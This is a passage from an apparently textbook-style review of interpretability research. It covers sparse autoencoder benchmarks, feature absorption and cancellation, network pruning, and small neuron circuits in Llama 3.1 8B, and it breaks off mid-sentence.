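In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested whether SAEs help with practical tasks. They assembled 113 yes-or-no questions about text, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a tweet is happy. They trained some classifiers on Gemma-2-9B's activations and others on the latents of an SAE.

An SAE computes its latents from the activations, so the latents can't contain extra information. They can help only by making a good classifier easier to learn. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore tried conditions in which learning is difficult: few examples, unbalanced classes, wrong labels, and test data that differed from the training data. The classifiers that used latents did not consistently beat the baselines. In a follow-up post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they say they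 saw promising gains several times, but the gains disappeared when they looked for a stronger baseline.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) on Google DeepMind's interpretability team compared SAEs with linear probes at detecting harmful intent in kinds of prompts that differed from the training examples. The SAEs did worse than the probes, which also take little compute, and partly for this reason the team gave fundamental SAE research a lower priority.

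Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested detection and steering on 500 concepts in *AxBench*. Four baselines detected concepts better than the SAE, including logistic regression and asking a language model whether the concept was present. To steer with the SAE, they picked the latent that best predicted the concept and increased its value while the model wrote a response. A language model judged whether the response was fluent, relevant and about the concept. Prompting and fine-tuning both worked better than the SAE.

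These benchmarks measure usefulness, and an SAE could do badly on them even if its latents were features. For example, if "basketball player" is not a single feature, a classifier that freely combines directions has an advantage over one latent. Prompting is hard to beat because developers train models to follow instructions.

Part of the steering result also came from how Wu and colleagues chose latents. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) selected and labelled latents with a supervised procedure and came close to the benchmark's results for LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains small additions to the weights. The dictionary contained better latents for steering than the original test used, but finding them required supervision. Jørgensen and Hansen also found that high sparsity may not be crucial for this kind of steering, which casts some doubt on the view that sparsity is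 what makes latents useful.

### How a general latent goes silent

A latent with a convincing description can fail to activate on some of the inputs it should cover. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) traced one cause to the sparsity objective. Suppose a model has a feature for animals and another for dogs, with perpendicular directions a and d of length 1. Every text about dogs is also about an animal, so its activation vector is a + d. The activation vector for a text about cats is just a.

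The correct dictionary has an animal latent and a dog latent, and both are active on dog texts. But the dog latent can take over some of the animal latent's work by pointing along d + δa, where δ is between 0 and 1. On dog texts, the animal latent then only has to supply the remaining 1 − δ:

(1 − δ)a + (d + δa) = a + d.

The reconstruction is still perfect. To get the right activations, the encoder gives the animal latent a weight of −δ on the dog direction. If we rescale the dog latent's direction to length 1, the L1 penalty on a dog text is

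λ(1 − δ + √(1 + δ²)),

which falls steadily from 2λ at δ = 0 to 1.41λ at δ = 1. At δ = 1, the animal latent is silent on every dog text but still active for cats. Anyone who uses it to detect animals will miss all the dogs. Chanin and colleagues proved the general result for a family of SAEs like this one: greater absorption leaves the reconstruction perfect and lowers the sparsity loss, as long as the specific feature sometimes occurs.

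Absorption doesn't require superposition, since the two directions here are perpendicular. It doesn't require an L1 penalty either. Training a TopK SAE also favors it, because full absorption uses one active latent where the correct dictionary uses two. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in SAEs trained on language models, and changing the SAE's size or sparsity did not eliminate it. Absorption is therefore a problem for sparse dictionaries in general whenever one feature implies another.

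A latent can also be inactive because two features point in opposite directions. When researchers match latents to known features, they often ignore the sign of the cosine similarity. A latent that points along one member of an antipodal pair then counts as a match for both, though it activates for only one. In the best SAE that Bal audited, 2 of the 22 matched features had a latent that never activated when the feature was present. This is partly a measurement problem, and a signed comparison would reveal it.

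### Features that cancel

Even if every latent points in the right direction, the latents' activations can be wrong. In *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) analysed a simplified SAE that has no biases or sparsity penalty and uses the same weights for encoding and decoding. They proved that if the feature directions form antipodal pairs or polygons, an SAE with exactly those directions achieves the lowest possible loss.

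In their first example, three features share two dimensions. Feature 1 has the direction (1, 0), feature 2 has (0, 1) and feature 3 has (0, −1). If their values are 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8, the activation vector is

h = (0.5, 1.0 − 0.8) = (0.5, 0.2).

Taking dot products with the three directions and applying the ReLU gives readings of 0.5, 0.2 and 0. Feature 2 was the strongest but now looks weaker than feature 1, and feature 3 has vanished. In the second example, three features spaced 120 degrees apart have values of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. Each reading loses half the sum of the other two values, so the results after the ReLU are 0.3, 0 and 0.

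A better training method can remove the λ/2 shrinkage that an L1 penalty causes, but not the shrinkage in the first example. There, h contains only the difference between features 2 and 3, so a better decoder would not help, just as with features 1 and 3 of the pentagon. The same ambiguity applies to the network's later layers if they receive only h.

Cui and colleagues proved that the best SAE recovers extremely sparse features if no two feature directions have a positive dot product. At most 2m directions in m dimensions can meet this condition, so the guarantee covers at most two features per dimension. By comparison, the SAEs that Korznikov and colleagues trained have 32 latents per dimension.

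As a remedy, Cui and colleagues propose giving less weight to reconstruction errors in dimensions that mix many features. They report that the latents become more interpretable, but reweighting the loss can't restore values that have already cancelled in h.

### Searching for unknown concepts

Peng and colleagues accept the negative results but argue that they concern only one use of SAEs. In the probing and steering benchmarks, the researcher first names a concept, then tries to detect or produce it. They argue that SAEs are better suited to finding concepts that nobody thought to ask about.

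Their main example is work by Movva and colleagues (2025) on questions such as why some news headlines attract more readers. Movva and colleagues train an SAE on embeddings of the texts, select latents that predict engagement, and have a language model describe them. Each description becomes a hypothesis, such as that headlines about a certain subject get more engagement. This method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than prompting a language model, topic modelling or counting short phrases, and human raters found the hypotheses more helpful.

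Flawed latents do less harm in this setting. Once researchers have a description of a latent's concept, they can label the headlines for that concept directly and stop using the latent. A latent for animals that misses dogs could still lead researchers to suspect that headlines about animals do well.

But the same tolerance makes success here weak evidence that latents are the network's features. A hypothesis needs only a latent whose activity predicts the outcome and is easy to describe, and soft-frozen SAEs have many latents that are easy to describe. The alternatives that Peng and colleagues list don't include a soft-frozen SAE. Explaining how a model works is more demanding. Lindsey and colleagues, for example, followed up their account of how a model plans rhymes with interventions on its computation.

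A search through thousands of latents will also find some that predict the outcome by chance. In *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, Enkhbayar (2025) addressed this by comparing each latent with an artificial copy with similar correlations but no connection of its own to the outcome. Of 512 highly active latents in Pythia-70M, 129 passed the test for sentiment in film reviews, with a target of at most 10% false discoveries. Enkhbayar regards the rest as noise or spurious correlations, but a latent unrelated to sentiment may still represent something else.

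Better training methods may yet recover more features, but success on artificial data is not enough to show that they do so in real models. The TopK SAE did by far the best on artificial data, where the features were known, but on Gemma its frozen versions were still competitive with the fully trained one, as they were for the other designs. Korznikov and colleagues recommend training frozen versions of every new kind of SAE with the same data and settings, and reporting the gap on each metric.

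## Pruning a network down to one skill

Pruning changes a network, whereas sparse autoencoders leave it as it is and describe its activations with a new set of directions. One early hope was that the smaller, pruned network would also be easier to understand. If most of a network's weights are superfluous, they might only obscure a simpler function.

*Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks* (Frankle and Bau, 2019) compares this hypothesis with two others. Pruning might not affect interpretability until the network loses accuracy, or it might make the network harder to interpret by forcing it to pack its concepts into fewer weights.

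### Counting interpretable units

They tested the three hypotheses on ResNet-50, an image classifier in which each unit produces a map of activations over the image. A technique called network dissection compares these maps with images in which every pixel is labelled for colours, textures, objects and scenes. It marks the places where a unit's activation is in its top 0.5%, and measures how much they overlap with the pixels labelled with a given concept. The unit counts as interpretable if the overlap is more than 5% of the area the two cover together.

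Each round of pruning removed 20% of the remaining weights, reset the others to their values from early in training, and retrained the network. After eight rounds, 16.8% of the weights remained. The network was as accurate as before, and about as many of the 2,048 units in its last group of layers were interpretable. Further pruning lowered both accuracy and the number of interpretable units. Three networks with different starting weights behaved alike, so pruning had not made this classifier easier to interpret.

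Individual units changed more than the totals did. After pruning removed 89% of the weights, nearly 80% of the originally interpretable units still passed the test, and about 70% of those responded to the same concept as before. So only a little over half of the originally interpretable units kept their concept.

The test is also lenient, because a unit that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars could pass by matching only one of those concepts. A steady count of passing units therefore doesn't show that each one represents a single feature. Frankle and Bau removed weights but kept every unit, so their result doesn't show what happens when whole units are removed. They note that removing entire filters might have quite different effects.

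A later paper, *Concept-Monitor* (2023), reports that repeated pruning increased the number of interpretable neurons in one layer, partly by adding neurons for simple concepts such as colours. The count comes from a network whose weights had been reset to their initial values and not yet retrained, so it reveals little about what a trained network represents.

### Scoring neurons by what their removal costs

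In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) removed whole neurons to isolate a skill. A model used only for programming also stores information about Roman history and home cooking. If each skill had its own neurons, one could delete the other neurons and keep a small programming model.

For each neuron g, they calculated an ablation score on examples of the wanted task:

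s_g = |average loss without g − average loss with g|.

They then deleted neurons in order, from the lowest score to the highest. In large models, testing every neuron separately takes too long, so they estimated the change in loss from its gradient:

ŝ_g = |Σ θᵢ ∂L/∂θᵢ|, summing over the weights θᵢ that belong to neuron g.

This is the attribution score. One calculation of the gradient gives the scores of all the neurons.

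Both scores measure each deletion separately, which causes trouble if neurons duplicate one another. Suppose two neurons carry the same signal and later layers need only one of them. Deleting either one alone doesn't change the loss, so both get an ablation score of zero, and the procedure deletes both. Because of the absolute value, a neuron whose removal would greatly improve the loss also ranks as important.

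### Two families of parity tasks

Michaud and colleagues first tried this on a small artificial task. Each input has six control bits and 18 task bits, three for each control bit. If a single control bit is on, the network must output the parity of that bit's three task bits, meaning whether the number of ones among them is odd or even. If three control bits are on, it must output the parity of all nine of their task bits.

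The training data contained two families of subtasks. One used control bits 0, 1 and 2, separately and all together, and the other used control bits 3, 4 and 5 in the same way. No task bit belonged to both families.

The combined subtasks are hard to learn without the simpler ones. In a larger version of the task, where the combined subtask involved 16 of 64 task bits, none of 40 networks learned that subtask from two billion examples of it alone. When the training data also included the simpler subtasks, 27 of 40 learned it within the same total number of examples.

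Brief retraining is a useful test of what pruning has removed. According to Michaud and colleagues, 1,000 training steps are too few to learn a combined subtask from scratch. If a pruned network regains the skill in that time, some of the old mechanism must have survived.

They trained networks with two hidden layers on both families and pruned them to keep only the first family's combined subtask. Accuracy fell quickly, though brief retraining restored it even in networks with many neurons missing. They then pruned as far as they could while still recovering 98% accuracy on the wanted subtask. They could often also recover part of the other family's combined subtask from these pruned networks, but in some they could not, and the outcome depended heavily on the random seed. Some neurons had high ablation scores for subtasks from both families.

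A shortage of neurons need not be the cause of this mixing. If s is the number of ones among three task bits, then

ReLU(s) − 2 ReLU(s − 1) + 2 ReLU(s − 2)

equals 0, 1, 0 and 1 for s = 0, 1, 2 and 3, so three neurons are enough to compute the parity. The control bit c can switch all three off if we add 3(c − 1) inside each ReLU. The six simple subtasks then need 18 neurons in the first hidden layer. Applying the same formula to their results takes three neurons per family in the second layer.

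Both families therefore fit into 24 neurons without sharing any. In related experiments, Michaud and colleagues used layers of 128 neurons, which would leave plenty of room. Networks of that size can still mix the families because ordinary training doesn't reward keeping them apart, as Michaud and colleagues also point out.

### A penalty on whole neurons

To give the network a reason to separate its skills, they added a group lasso penalty to the loss:

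R = Σ √(Σ θᵢ²).

The inner sum covers the weights of one neuron, and the outer sum covers all neurons, so R adds up the lengths of the neurons' weight vectors. If one neuron's weight vector has length 1 and three others have length 0, R is 1. If the same total squared length is spread evenly over all four, each has length 0.5 and R is 2. A penalty on squared weights would be the same in both cases, but the group penalty favours using few neurons and setting the weights of the rest to zero.

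Michaud and colleagues trained the parity networks for another 10,000 steps with this penalty, using only the combined subtask they wanted to keep. Afterwards they could delete more neurons than before without losing that skill. They could not recover the other family's combined subtask at any level of pruning.

The penalty seems to have done most of the work. During this extra training, the unwanted family contributed nothing to the wanted task, so weights that served only that family added to the penalty without reducing the loss. Training could remove them before any pruning took place. It could also move the wanted skill to different neurons. The neurons that remain may be easier to interpret, but they need not tell us how the original network arranged its features. (Other researchers avoid this rearrangement by training for sparse weights from the start.)

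### Python in Llama-3.2-1B

Michaud and colleagues then tried to prune Llama-3.2-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters, while keeping its ability to predict the next token in Python files. They scored the MLP neurons by attribution and deleted those with the lowest scores. The loss on Python rose quickly, even when they had removed only a small share of the neurons. Training with the group penalty made the rise less steep but slightly increased the unpruned model's loss.

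Further training on Python repaired most of the damage, even in models trained without the penalty. Pruning and then retraining looked more efficient overall, so the researchers used this approach for their main comparisons.

In one comparison, the researchers removed half of the neurons and 20% of the residual stream's coordinates from two copies of the model, choosing what to remove by attribution in one copy and at random in the other. The attribution-pruned copy did better at first. But by step 5,365 of retraining, when that copy had returned to the original model's loss of about 1.3, the randomly pruned copy had reached 1.301.

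Pruning still made good small models. On Python, a pruned and retrained Llama-3.2-1B needed much less data to reach a given loss than a network of the same size trained from scratch. This held whether the new network learned from the text alone or by distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate the predictions of a larger one, here Llama-3.1-8B. The comparison does not count the data used for Llama-3.2-1B's original training, so it applies to people who already have a general model. Michaud and colleagues call the result tentative because they did not tune the training settings for each model size.

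Pruning also beat distillation on handwritten digits. The task was to recognise even digits with at least 97% accuracy, starting from a network trained on all ten digits. Only the pruning methods could reliably do this with fewer than 25 hidden neurons.

### Does random pruning point to superposition?

If features are spread over neurons like random directions, it shouldn't matter much which neurons one deletes, because each feature loses roughly the same share of its squared length. The Llama result is consistent with this, and Michaud and colleagues connect it to Bricken and colleagues' finding that most features involve many neurons. But features can be spread over neurons without superposition, and several other explanations also fit the result.

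The retraining alone might have made the two models equal. If it used the same batch size as the researchers' other runs, 5,365 steps amount to about 350 million tokens of Python. After that much training, two damaged models can reach the same loss even if they started with very different features intact. The loss before retraining is better evidence about the original network, and it was lower for the model pruned by attribution, which suggests that some neurons did matter more to Python than others.

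The attribution score was also little better than chance for choosing which coordinates of the residual stream to prune. On one batch of Python files, the logarithms of the attribution score and the true ablation score had a correlation of only 0.05 for those coordinates, compared with 0.80 for neurons. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that a more sophisticated way of choosing what to prune might separate the skills better.

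Even with a perfect score, a rotation could produce the same failure, as it did in the two-neuron layer with orthogonal features. Redundancy is another possibility. If many neurons carry copies of the same feature, a random selection will usually leave some copies behind, and retraining can strengthen them.

Python is also a poor candidate for a separable skill. Predicting a Python file requires arithmetic, a way to track open brackets, and English for the comments and variable names. Many of the features this takes are also used for other kinds of text, so even a network with one neuron per feature would not divide cleanly into Python neurons and all the others.

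Michaud and colleagues showed that an unwanted skill could survive pruning in the parity networks, but they didn't measure what the pruned Llama models could still do outside Python. We don't know whether knowledge of Roman history or cooking survived, so the Llama experiment offers no direct evidence that those skills share neurons with Python. Superposition would explain the Llama results, but those results would not be surprising without it.

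### What weight pruning does to latents

Another way to study pruning is to compare sparse autoencoder latents before and after it. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) did this in *How Pruning Reshapes Features* for Gemma 3 1B, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. They removed weights but no neurons, and did not retrain the models afterwards.

They used two pruning methods. Magnitude pruning sets the smallest weights to zero. Wanda multiplies the size of each weight by the typical size of the input it acts on and removes the weights with the smallest products, so a small weight can survive if its input is large.

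They trained a separate TopK SAE on the residual stream of each original (dense) model and each pruned model. A latent from the dense model counted as surviving if it and a latent from the pruned model were each other's closest match, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. At 30% pruning, 52% of latents in Gemma 3 survived magnitude pruning and 67% survived Wanda.

Rare latents survived much more often than common ones. The table compares the least frequently active fifth of latents with the most frequently active fifth. It also shows the model's perplexity on Wikipedia text, where lower is better.

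| Model and pruning | Perplexity before → after | Survival, rarest fifth | Survival, most frequent fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, magnitude 30% | 64 → 333 | 76.0% | 14.6% |
| Gemma 3, Wanda 30% | 64 → 822 | 85.2% | 35.1% |
| Gemma 3, Wanda 50% | 64 → 34,020 | 65.2% | 0.6% |
| Gemma 2, magnitude 30% | 410 → 2,359 | 26.5% | 13.0% |
| Gemma 2, Wanda 30% | 410 → 489 | 86.7% | 55.0% |
| Llama 3.2, Wanda 30% | 17.7 → 20.9 | 95.7% | 56.5% |
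| Llama 3.2, magnitude 50% | 17.7 → 2,583 | 77.2% | 1.5% |

In 11 of 17 conditions, survival fell at every step from the rarest fifth of features to the most frequent. Borobia and colleagues suggest that common features depend on weights that many features share, while rare ones use more specialised weights that pruning is less likely to disturb.

That is hard to accept given the perplexities. After Wanda removed half of its weights, Gemma 3 was practically useless as a language model, yet about 65% of its rarest latents still counted as surviving. Survival didn't match performance with 30% of the weights removed either. Wanda preserved more of Gemma 3's latents than magnitude pruning did, but left the model with a higher perplexity. Llama with 30% of its weights removed by Wanda is a better test case because it still works, and it shows the same pattern in a milder form.

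Gemma 2's perplexity of 410 before pruning is implausibly high. Borobia and colleagues suspect this is partly because they used short passages of 256 tokens.

They also asked whether the surviving latents matter more to the model's output. For each model, they took the 100 latents with the best matches and the 100 with the worst, deleted them one at a time, and measured how much the next-token predictions changed. The two groups had nearly identical effects. In the dense Gemma 3, for example, the average divergence was 0.695 for the well-matched latents and 0.696 for the poorly matched ones.

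This test probably could not have detected a difference. As Borobia and colleagues describe it, they replaced the model's activations with the SAE's reconstruction, minus one latent, and compared the resulting predictions with the original ones. The divergence includes the effect of the SAE's reconstruction error, which was 37% of the variance in the dense Gemma 3. Only 64 of that SAE's 9,216 latents are active on any token, so deleting a typical latent changes nothing on more than 99% of tokens. If the reconstruction error accounted for nearly all of the divergence, any two groups of latents would produce similar divergences.

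### How far two autoencoders agree

To interpret the survival rates, we need to know how well two SAEs trained on the same model match. Borobia and colleagues trained three to five SAEs per condition, differing only in the random seed. Between 1.1% and 3.9% of the latents matched across seeds.

Paulo and Belrose (2026) found much better agreement in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They counted two latents as a match only if both their encoder weights and their decoder directions matched. In SAEs with about 32,000 latents, trained on an MLP block of Pythia-160M, 42% of latents matched. In SAEs with 131,000 latents, trained on Llama 3 8B, 30% did. Larger dictionaries agreed less, and longer training improved agreement.

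In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2. On average, a latent from one SAE had a match in about 75% of the others, with matches judged only by decoder direction. Most latents reappeared either in nearly every SAE or in almost none.

Borobia and colleagues may have found so little agreement because they trained their SAEs on only 1.5 million tokens, while Paulo and Belrose used eight billion for Pythia. Borobia and colleagues consider low agreement normal for large TopK SAEs, but the other two experiments also used TopK SAEs.

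Latents without a match in another SAE can still be meaningful. Paulo and Belrose found many that were easy to describe, such as one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Even when they compared nine SAEs, about 35% of the latents in a given SAE appeared in none of the others. They conclude that an SAE is a useful way to divide up the activations rather than a complete list of the features the model uses.

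Gerasimov and colleagues found that the latents that failed to reappear spanned similar subspaces in every SAE. The SAEs apparently learned different directions within a shared region. PCA has a similar ambiguity when several components have equal variance. Removing the unstable latents also changed the reconstruction and the model's loss much less than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many to allow for their lower activity.

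### A shared starting point

The survival rates that Borobia and colleagues report are surprisingly high given how much SAEs vary with the random seed. Two SAEs trained on the same intact model with different seeds shared less than 4% of their latents, but an SAE trained on a pruned model could share more than half of its latents with one trained on the original. This is probably because the matched SAEs began training with the same random weights, though Borobia and colleagues take the gap as confirmation that they were measuring real effects of pruning.

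The SAEs compared across models plausibly shared starting weights, but this is an inference because the paper does not say so outright. Comparisons between conditions used seed 0 as the reference, and it is hard to see how SAEs with different starting weights could agree better across two models than within one.

If it is right, some latents match because they never moved far. Suppose two latents start in the same direction, and training turns each until its cosine similarity with that direction is c. If they turn in unrelated ways, their similarity to each other is c². Any c above 0.84 then puts the pair above the matching threshold of 0.7, even though the two latents have learned nothing in common. Korznikov and colleagues found that most directions barely moved in one of their training runs.

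Rare latents would benefit most. A TopK SAE mainly adjusts a latent's direction when the latent is active, so a rarely active latent gets few updates and may stay near its starting point. This would produce the pattern in the table whether or not the pruned model preserved its rare features.

Comparisons between different seeds usually show the opposite pattern. Gerasimov and colleagues found that latents missing from other SAEs were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for those that kept reappearing. In Paulo and Belrose's data, the most frequent latents had counterparts in every other SAE and the rarest had none, although the relationship was less regular for latents of intermediate frequency.

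The suspected error also has a precedent. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that every SAE in Gemma Scope, a public collection for the Gemma 2 models, started from the same seed. They warn that another group's success in matching latents across layers of those models probably depended on the shared seed.

Starting the SAEs from the same seed cannot fully explain why latents survived, because survival fell steeply as pruning increased. When magnitude pruning removed 60% of Gemma 3's weights, only 1.2% of latents survived, no more than the share that match between SAEs trained from different seeds. The activations had presumably changed so much that training produced different latents despite the shared seed. A direct check would compare the latents of the dense model's seed 0 SAE with those of the pruned model's seed 1 SAE. Borobia and colleagues already have the SAEs needed.

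### Using an old autoencoder on a pruned model

Reusing the original model's SAE instead of training a new one avoids the matching problem. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) found that SAEs trained on an original model work only slightly less well for interpreting its compressed version than new SAEs do. Pruning the original SAE worked about as well as training a new one on the pruned model.

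Gupte, Zhang and Khalili (2026), in *When Pruning Meets Interpretability*, worked out when an unchanged SAE should keep working. Suppose that pruning changes a weight matrix by ΔW, so that an input x produces an output that differs by ΔWx. They call the average squared length of this difference the perturbation energy, ε². If L is the largest factor by which the SAE can magnify a change in its input, then

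√(error after pruning) ≤ √(error before pruning) + (1 + L)ε,

where the error is the SAE's average squared reconstruction error.

To see why the choice of pruning method matters, suppose an output depends on two inputs, one with typical size 0.1 and weight 1, and the other with typical size 2 and weight 0.5. Magnitude pruning removes the smaller weight, which changes the output by about 1. Wanda compares the products of weight and input size, 0.1 and 1, and removes the other weight, so the output changes by only about 0.1 and the perturbation energy is a hundred times lower.

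A third method, SparseGPT, also accounts for how inputs vary together. If two inputs are always equal and have weights of 0.5 and −0.5, their effects cancel, and deleting both weights changes nothing. Wanda can't detect this because it scores each weight separately.

Gupte and colleagues removed half of the weights from four models and tested existing SAEs on them. The table shows averages over the layers of Gemma-2-2B. The correlation score measures how well deleting latents removes a misleading association, such as one between gender and profession. The selectivity score measures whether deleting the latents for one concept leaves other concepts unaffected. Higher is better for all three.

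| Pruning method | Variance explained | Correlation score | Selectivity score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.88 | 0.28 | 0.045 |
| Magnitude | 0.79 | 0.18 | 0.013 |
| Wanda | 0.86 | 0.25 | 0.033 |
| SparseGPT | 0.85 | 0.23 | 0.033 |

Magnitude pruning was the most harmful method here, as the theory suggests. The edits degraded far more than the reconstruction, so a researcher who checked only the variance explained could miss most of the damage. The theory is less successful at ranking the other two methods. SparseGPT approximates the perturbation energy more closely than Wanda, but Wanda scored slightly higher on reconstruction and on removing correlations.

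The bound also doesn't explain why the middle layers were damaged most, since their own perturbation energy was the lowest. Gupte and colleagues suspect that damage from earlier layers accumulates there, so they removed only 20% of the weights in the first layers and raised the share to 60% by the middle of the network, keeping the average at 50%. This lowered the model's perplexity from 212 to 148 with Wanda and from 141 to 98 with SparseGPT.

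These perplexities are still high, so an SAE can describe a pruned model fairly well even when the model predicts text badly. An unchanged SAE also cannot add new directions if pruning alters the features themselves. Gupte and colleagues leave it to future work to train new SAEs on the pruned models and compare the latents. To be informative, that comparison should include SAEs trained from different seeds.

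## Small circuits of neurons in Llama 3.1

When Michaud and colleagues pruned a Llama model to keep only its Python skills, deleting even a small share of the neurons raised the loss quickly. Narrower behaviours need far fewer neurons. In two studies from 2026, groups of two to about 200 neurons controlled particular behaviours of Llama 3.1 8B, which has about 459,000 neurons. These results are the strongest evidence against dismissing neurons as units of explanation. But a small group of neurons can control a behaviour even if no neuron in the group has a single meaning.

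### Dedicated and shared neurons

Gurnee and colleagues, who found the French-text neurons in Pythia, had already studied how many neurons a feature needs. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), they trained probes to detect a feature from only k neurons, and varied k. A single neuron tracks the feature if a probe does well with k = 1, and several neurons represent it together if the probe keeps improving as k grows.

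In middle layers, properties of the wider context, such as the language of a passage, often had a neuron that seemed dedicated to them. In early layers, by contrast, many features depended on combinations of neurons that also responded to other things, which Gurnee and colleagues interpreted as superposition.

A probe can find a neuron that the model barely uses, as it did with the French-text neurons. Circuit researchers test for use directly, by ablating everything outside a small set of components and checking whether the behaviour remains.

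### Faithfulness and completeness

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) looks for the circuit behind subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. Given the unfinished sentence "The parents", the model should give "are" a higher probability than "is". Harder sentences have other words between the subject and the verb, as in "The secretaries near the cars". Each sentence is paired with a version that switches the subject between singular and plural. For each of four sentence types, the researchers selected circuits using 300 pairs and tested them on 40 others.

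They measured the behaviour by the gap between the model's scores for the correct and the incorrect verb. Let G be the average gap in the intact model and G₀ the gap when all candidate components are ablated. Let G₁ be the gap when only the circuit is left intact, and G₂ the gap when only the circuit is ablated. Then

faithfulness = (G₁ − G₀)/(G − G₀)

completeness = (G₂ − G₀)/(G − G₀).

A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, so a lower completeness score is better, despite the name. Suppose the gap is 5 in the intact model and 1 with everything ablated. If the circuit alone gives a gap of 4.6, its faithfulness is 0.9. If ablating only the circuit leaves a gap of 1.4, its completeness is 0.1.

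Both measures are necessary because a model may have two separate sets of neurons that can each produce the behaviour. Either set alone then has a faithfulness near 1. But ablating one set changes little, so its completeness is also near 1, which shows that the circuit is missing something.

Faithfulness compares averages, so a circuit can score 1 even if it makes the gap too large for some sentences and too small for others.

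### Before and after the output projection

In Llama's MLP blocks, the activation of a neuron is a product of two numbers,

SiLU(g·x) × (u·x),

where x is the residual-stream vector, g and u are the neuron's own weights, and SiLU is a smooth relative of the ReLU. The vector of all these activations is h, and the block's output is W_out h.

The block computes each coordinate of h as a separate product, which gives h a privileged basis. The output W_out h is added to the residual stream, whose axes are arbitrary, so it has no privileged basis.

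Earlier research on circuits used coordinates of the MLP output as its "neuron" baseline. When Arora and colleagues used the activations in h instead, the circuits became about 100 times smaller. They hypothesize that the privileged basis is the reason.

The geometry makes it plausible that a circuit needs fewer neurons than output coordinates. In Llama 3.1 8B, the vector of neuron activations, h, has 14,336 coordinates and the output has 4,096. If only one neuron is active, the output is a multiple of one column of W_out, which generally has nonzero entries in all 4,096 coordinates. If that column points in a random direction, 41 coordinates picked at random retain about 1% of its squared length. Preserving the effect of one neuron therefore requires keeping many output coordinates. The residual-stream coordinates that Cunningham and colleagues tested in 2023 have the same weakness.

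### Scoring the neurons

To build a circuit, Arora and colleagues gave every neuron an attribution score and kept the highest-scoring ones. They first calculated the scores with integrated gradients. Suppose a neuron's activation is 2 for "The parents" and 0 for "The parent". The method moves the activation from 0 to 2 in ten steps, calculates at each step how sensitive the verb gap is to the neuron, and multiplies the average sensitivity by 2. This takes ten backward passes through the network and still gives only an estimate. Circuits chosen this way were somewhat larger than circuits of SAE latents.

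A second method, RelP, needs one backward pass. For a given input, it treats the attention weights, the normalisation factors and the nonlinear part of SiLU as constants, and calculates the sensitivity in this simplified network. When two values are multiplied together, RelP also halves the score of each to avoid double counting. In 2 × 3 = 6, for example, multiplying each factor by its gradient gives each a score of 6, or 12 in total, and halving the scores brings the total back to 6. The simplification affects only the scores, and the researchers tested the resulting circuits on the original network.

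With RelP, circuits of about 200 neurons achieved nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, making them about as small as SAE circuits. The SAEs came from a public collection for Llama and had eight times as many latents as dimensions. Unlike neuron circuits, SAE circuits could also include the SAE's reconstruction error as a component, although nobody can say what that error represents.

A circuit with few neurons isn't necessarily simple, though. In another experiment, Arora and colleagues started with the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons and removed connections between them. They had to keep about 100,000 connections for faithfulness to stay above 80%.

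The test also makes small circuits easier to find. Ablation fixes a neuron at its average activation, so the neuron still supplies whatever the sentences have in common, including the signal that a verb should come next. The circuit only has to supply the difference between singular and plural. The sentence pairs hold almost everything else constant, like the contrast sets that helped PCA. The score also ignores all words except the two verb forms, and the test leaves the attention blocks intact. Agreement in four kinds of sentence is a much narrower task than predicting Python files.

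However, these conditions applied equally to MLP outputs, and circuits there were still far larger, so the choice of axes evidently matters even for a task this narrow.

### From Dallas to Austin

A harder case is the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" Lindsey and colleagues had used cross-layer transcoders to trace another model's steps from Dallas to Texas to Austin. Arora and colleagues looked for the same steps among the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

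In Llama 3.1, each of 257 neurons contributed at least 0.5% of the combined score of the five most likely next tokens. Of these, 23 whose automatically generated descriptions seemed especially meaningful were sorted into six groups, such as "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Multiplying a group's activations by some factor changed the model's top prediction for every group except "state". Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states instead.

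One neuron in layer 23 had a large effect by itself. It is described as responding to the word "is" in references to state capitals. Changing its activation could switch most answers in a set of 50 similar questions from the capital to the state, for example from Austin to Texas.

Some neurons have a role in this circuit that their general description doesn't suggest. One neuron in the "say Austin" group is described as responding to "words ending in 'un'", and one in the "Dallas" group responds mainly to Houston. The group names describe only what the neurons do for this question. Because the researchers chose the 23 neurons for their clear descriptions, we can't use the circuit to estimate how common such mismatches are among the 257.

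### Searching ten million prompts

In both experiments, the researchers chose the task. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) instead searched for groups of neurons that Llama 3.1 8B uses together, then asked what the groups do.

They ran the model on ten million prompts from educational web pages, Wikipedia and mathematical texts, plus about half a million chosen for particular behaviours. At the last token of each prompt, they multiplied every neuron's activation by the gradient of the log-probability of the model's top prediction. They kept the five neurons per layer whose products had the largest absolute values.

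Next, they linked pairs of neurons that appeared together in these lists far more often than chance would predict. For example, two neurons that each appear for 10% of prompts will appear together for about 1% by chance. They then used a standard algorithm to divide the resulting graph into tightly linked groups. They ran it at six settings, from coarse to fine, and kept groups of up to 128 neurons.

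They then tested the groups on another ten million prompts. Each test takes place within a set of layers that contain members of the group, and measures how far the model's predictions move (the Kullback–Leibler divergence). A few neurons that score highly on more than 20% of all prompts count as "always on", and stay active in the last two tests. A group explains a prompt if

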